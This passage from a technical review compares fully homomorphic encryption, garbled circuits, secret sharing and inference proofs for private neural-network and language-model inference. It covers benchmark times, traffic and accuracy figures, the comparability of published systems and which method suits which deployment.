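With FHE, by contrast, most of the delay comes from computation. A 100-token answer from Bel-0 takes about a minute to compute and a tenth of a second to transfer at 100 megabits per second, so a faster connection would hardly help. The exception is the upload of the evaluation keys, which takes an hour, but this adds only 3.6 seconds per request if the user sends a thousand requests.

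### The same small network under FHE and garbled circuits

In *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov (2025) ran a two-layer network with three numerical inputs under both FHE and garbled circuits on the same machine. They used CKKS for FHE and TinyGarble2.0 for garbled circuits. Both versions assume semi-honest parties. Without protection, the network takes 0.24 milliseconds to run.

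| | Garbled circuits | FHE |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.04 s | 4.8 s |
| Peak memory, client | 11 MB | 705 MB |
| Peak memory, server | 11 MB | 1,054 MB |
| Traffic | 3.8 MiB | 151.5 MiB |
| Rounds | 7 | 1 |
| Largest deviation from the original output | 23% | 122% |

FHE looks far worse on every measure except rounds of communication. Cheerla and colleagues attribute its 20,000-fold slowdown largely to slow operations on ciphertexts, but they report that setup took about 4.8 seconds and each layer only about 0.02 seconds. A client that reused its keys would therefore wait roughly 0.04 seconds for the two layers, about as long as with garbled circuits.

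Setup also accounts for nearly all of FHE's 151.5 MiB of traffic, and each further inference adds about 1 MiB. A garbled circuit works only once, so the server has to send a new one for each inference. After about 55 inferences, FHE would have used less traffic in total.

On a connection with a delay of 70 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second, the formula gives 0.85 seconds for each garbled-circuit inference. FHE would take about 18 seconds for the first inference and 0.2 seconds for each later one. FHE is therefore faster for a client with many requests, which reverses the ranking in the table.

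The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how encryption affects accuracy, because most of the deviation probably comes from substituted activation functions and very little from CKKS noise. The garbled circuit computes ReLU exactly, while the FHE version replaces it with a square, so an input of −3 gives 9 instead of 0. Cheerla and colleagues kept the weights fixed, so the network could not adapt to the square, whereas CryptoNets was trained with it. Both versions also approximate the sigmoid by 0.5 + 0.197x − 0.004x², which gives −0.13 at x = −3, although a sigmoid is never negative.

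The test is also too small to show FHE's main strength, processing many values in one ciphertext, because its three inputs occupy only three of the 8,192 slots. Cheerla and colleagues estimate that garbled circuits for five to ten layers would need 8.5 to 17 MiB, but this estimate applies only to layers this small. Garbled circuits are only one component of secret-sharing systems, and a test between one client and one server cannot show how several servers would perform.

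### Which published systems can be compared

In October 2026, Das and colleagues examined how far the published results for private transformers can be compared at all. For each of 62 systems from 2022 to July 2026, they filled in a standard card with what the paper reports. They then checked all 1,891 pairs of cards on eight points:

- which data the system protects
- who may cheat, and how many parties take part
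- the kind of model
- how far the designers changed the model or approximated it
- which phases the reported time covers
- whether the time is an average over a batch
- the network
- whether the paper gives enough detail for a comparison

They call two systems directly comparable only if they match on all eight criteria. In 395 pairs, both systems ran the same kind of model. In 277 of those, they also treated the model similarly, and 58 of those 277 also matched on secrecy, threats and the phases timed. Only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, matched on all eight. NEXUS is an FHE system from 2025, and Euston is a later system whose developers reimplemented NEXUS for the comparison. Even these two papers differ on whether the total time should include the client's preparation.

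Some pairs fail because the papers omit details. BOLT and BumbleBee, in which a client and a server run BERT-base together, match on six points. But the BOLT paper does not state whether its times are batch averages, and the BumbleBee paper gives the number of rounds only for individual components. Most pairs would still fail if the papers reported every detail. When Das and colleagues counted every unknown as a match, only 93 pairs, or 5%, passed.

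The test for threats and parties ruled out 1,422 pairs, more than any other test. Its results depend partly on how the parties are classified, and a language model that independently read the papers chose the same category in only 63% of cases. Das and colleagues resolved the disagreements by going back to the papers. Other auditors might draw the categories differently and find a few more comparable pairs, but probably not enough for a general ranking.

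Das and colleagues also asked where each claimed speedup came from.

| Main source of the improvement | Papers |
|---|---|
| A better protocol | 22 |
| A different task or a modified model | 17 |
| Several sources, none dominant | 11 |
| Weaker security assumptions | 5 |
| Only one component timed | 4 |
| Different hardware or network | 3 |

A better protocol contributed to the gains in 49 papers but was never the only cause. The exact split is uncertain because the independent reading gave the same labels for only 37 papers. The broader finding is more certain, since only two papers had a properly matched baseline even under the most lenient labelling.

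NEXUS's time per token depends heavily on batching. It averages 52 seconds when 32 requests are processed together, but Das and colleagues put the time for a single request at about 28 minutes. SIGMA's time of 38 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters covers only the online phase. Each query also uses up 419 GB of keys from the dealer, which take about six minutes to deliver at the 9.4 gigabits per second of SIGMA's test network and would take more than nine hours at 100 megabits per second.

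Company announcements have the same problem. De Poorter describes Bel-0 as more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, but doesn't name the prototypes or their hardware. Part of the speedup must come from extra hardware, since Bel-0 uses eight GPUs and Themis uses only one.

### Five methods side by side

The models in the table below are as similar as possible. The first three rows are for BERT-base with 128 input tokens, and the others are for Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters. The times for MOAI and Themis come from Fan and colleagues, those for Bel-0 from Belfort, and those for PUMA from Das and colleagues. The proof time comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published figures. Mosformer's figures include preparation. Cells are blank where there is no comparable measurement.

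| Method | Model | Hardware | Network | Time | Traffic | Accuracy loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE without verification (MOAI) | BERT-base | one H200 GPU | | 141 s | | | hides the input |
| Semi-honest shares (Mosformer without checks) | BERT-base | three servers | local | 343 s | 41.6 GB | | hides the input |
| Malicious-secure shares (Mosformer) | BERT-base | three servers | local | 607 s | 72.0 GB | | hides the input and stops if one server cheats |
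| FHE without verification (Themis) | Llama 3 8B | one H100 GPU | | 366 s for a 128-token prompt | | perplexity up 0.12, measured without encryption | hides the input |
| FHE without verification (Bel-0) | Llama 3.1 8B | eight B200 GPUs | | 0.6 s per token | 1.4 MB per 100-token answer | | hides the input |
| Semi-honest shares (PUMA) | LLaMA-7B | three servers | 20 Gbit/s | 164 s per further token | 2.1 GB per token | | hides the input |
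| Plain inference with a proof | Llama 3 8B | one processor core | | 150 s per token | | | checks the answer but shows the server the input |
| Verifiable FHE | | | | | | | hides the input and checks the answer |

For BERT-base, MOAI is faster than either version of Mosformer when preparation time is included. If the servers prepare in advance, the malicious-secure version of Mosformer takes 59 seconds, less than half of MOAI's time, and also checks the computation. However, its online phase sends 4.6 GB, so if all of that crossed a single link slower than about 450 megabits per second, MOAI would be faster even with no network delay. The hardware also differs, so these timings are not a precise comparison of the methods.

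For the Llama models, the FHE system Bel-0 generates tokens nearly 300 times as fast as the secret-sharing system PUMA, although FHE is usually expected to be slower. PUMA dates from 2023 and ran on much less modern hardware, so the difference does not show that FHE needs less computation. Data transfer explains little of PUMA's delay. PUMA takes 164 seconds per token, and sending the 2.1 GB each token requires takes less than one second at 20 gigabits per second. Secret-sharing systems for language models would therefore probably gain more from better processors and fewer rounds of communication than from a faster connection.

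Bel-0 also makes some projections by Das and colleagues look too pessimistic. They scaled up NEXUS's running time in proportion to model size and estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take 7.6 minutes per token under FHE. The same scaling gives about five seconds for Bel-0, if its memory use allowed a model that large. Their estimates for secret sharing range from 115 seconds per token for SIGMA, plus 1.4 TB of keys, to 27 minutes for PUMA. The models in these projections are at least five times as large as any the systems have run, so the figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

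The proof time is due more to the use of a single processor core than to the method. Sable takes 0.023 seconds on a GPU to prove each token from a model four times as large. noze also warns against comparing the 150 seconds with Attestable's reported speed, since the model, hardware and conditions all differ.

The row for verifiable FHE is blank because nobody seems to have timed a full proof for an encrypted transformer. The table includes only measurements, so it omits the earlier estimate for Themis.

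### What the headline times leave out

Of the 62 papers that Das and colleagues examined, 42 report times labelled end-to-end, 11 report only the online phase and 9 leave out something else. Omitting preparation lowers the reported times of secret-sharing systems the most. Mosformer's preparation, for example, takes nine times as long as its online phase.

A reported end-to-end time can omit the client's work. Fan and colleagues count only the server's computation, although their client splits the prompt into tokens, looks up a vector for each and encrypts the result. For Llama 3 8B, the lookup table is about 1 GB, which is no problem for a clinic's computer but inconvenient on a phone. Encryption is usually quick, as it was for Google's fraud detector. Generating the keys takes longer, but the client does it only once.

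The number of machines affects the price. MOAI occupies one GPU for 141 seconds. Mosformer occupies three servers for up to 607 seconds each, or about 1,800 server-seconds in total, and the clinic ultimately pays for all three. Bel-0 takes 0.6 seconds per token but uses almost five GPU-seconds. Systems with a dealer need an additional machine and an operator whom the clinic trusts.

Failed runs also add to the total. If a fraction p of runs stop because of faults, the client needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so a failure rate of 10% means 11% more runs. Under secret sharing, each attempt uses up fresh random numbers. A clinic whose Mosformer run failed would get its answer a minute later if the servers had spare random numbers ready, and ten minutes later if they did not. A malicious server could also make every attempt fail, and then the formula doesn't apply.

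With FHE, if a value leaves the interval the polynomials were designed for, a second attempt will almost certainly fail too, because the server evaluates the same polynomials on the same values. The clinic would have to ask for a version with wider intervals, which would reveal to the server that the scan was unusual. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) reports that, in a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, small changes to normal images caused overflows that made up to 47% of the outputs unrecoverable. Unmodified images should fail much less often.

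Papers report accuracy less consistently than computation, traffic or delay. A perplexity score for Llama, a percentage deviation for a toy network and a failure rate for small photographs can't be combined into one ranking. To measure the effect on its own diagnoses, a clinic would need to run the exact encrypted or secret-shared version of its model on its own labelled scans and count how many diagnoses changed.

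### Matching the method to the use

Das and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to the main constraint. They suggest FHE or mixed protocols with few rounds for connections with long delays, FHE where bandwidth is scarce, and secret sharing for fast local networks. Where a third party can be trusted not to collude, they suggest protocols that use its help. This advice is sensible, but it matters which connection is slow. A clinic with a poor connection can still use secret sharing if the servers have a good connection to each other, because the clinic uploads only its shares.

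FHE suits small networks and jobs that can wait. A fraud detector that answers in two seconds is already practical for many purposes, and Bel-0 could summarise short records overnight. Encrypted language models are still far from practical deployment for conversation, long documents and large models. Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that this was true of encrypted language models in general, but since Bel-0 appeared, that claim has been too broad for overnight jobs on short texts. FHE also suits clients that send many requests under one key, because they upload their keys only once. It is a poor choice for a client with a single urgent question and no keys on the server.

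Semi-honest secret sharing suits institutions that already trust each other to follow the protocol, such as hospitals running a joint study on a fast network. If a server might cheat, as the clinic fears, malicious-secure sharing is the better choice, provided the servers have time to prepare between patients. A hospital with a steady stream of emergencies would need enough servers to finish the preparation for each new scan, and would rent too few if it counted only the online time.

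Plain inference with a proof suits inputs that the server may read. For instance, a company that has a model classify public documents needs to know that the server used the right model and computed correctly, but it doesn't need to keep the documents private. Proofs are also useful for checking a stored answer later, when a delay of minutes is acceptable. Verifiable FHE would suit a client that trusts neither its current operator nor a second one, but for now such a client must either use a very small function or do without the proof.
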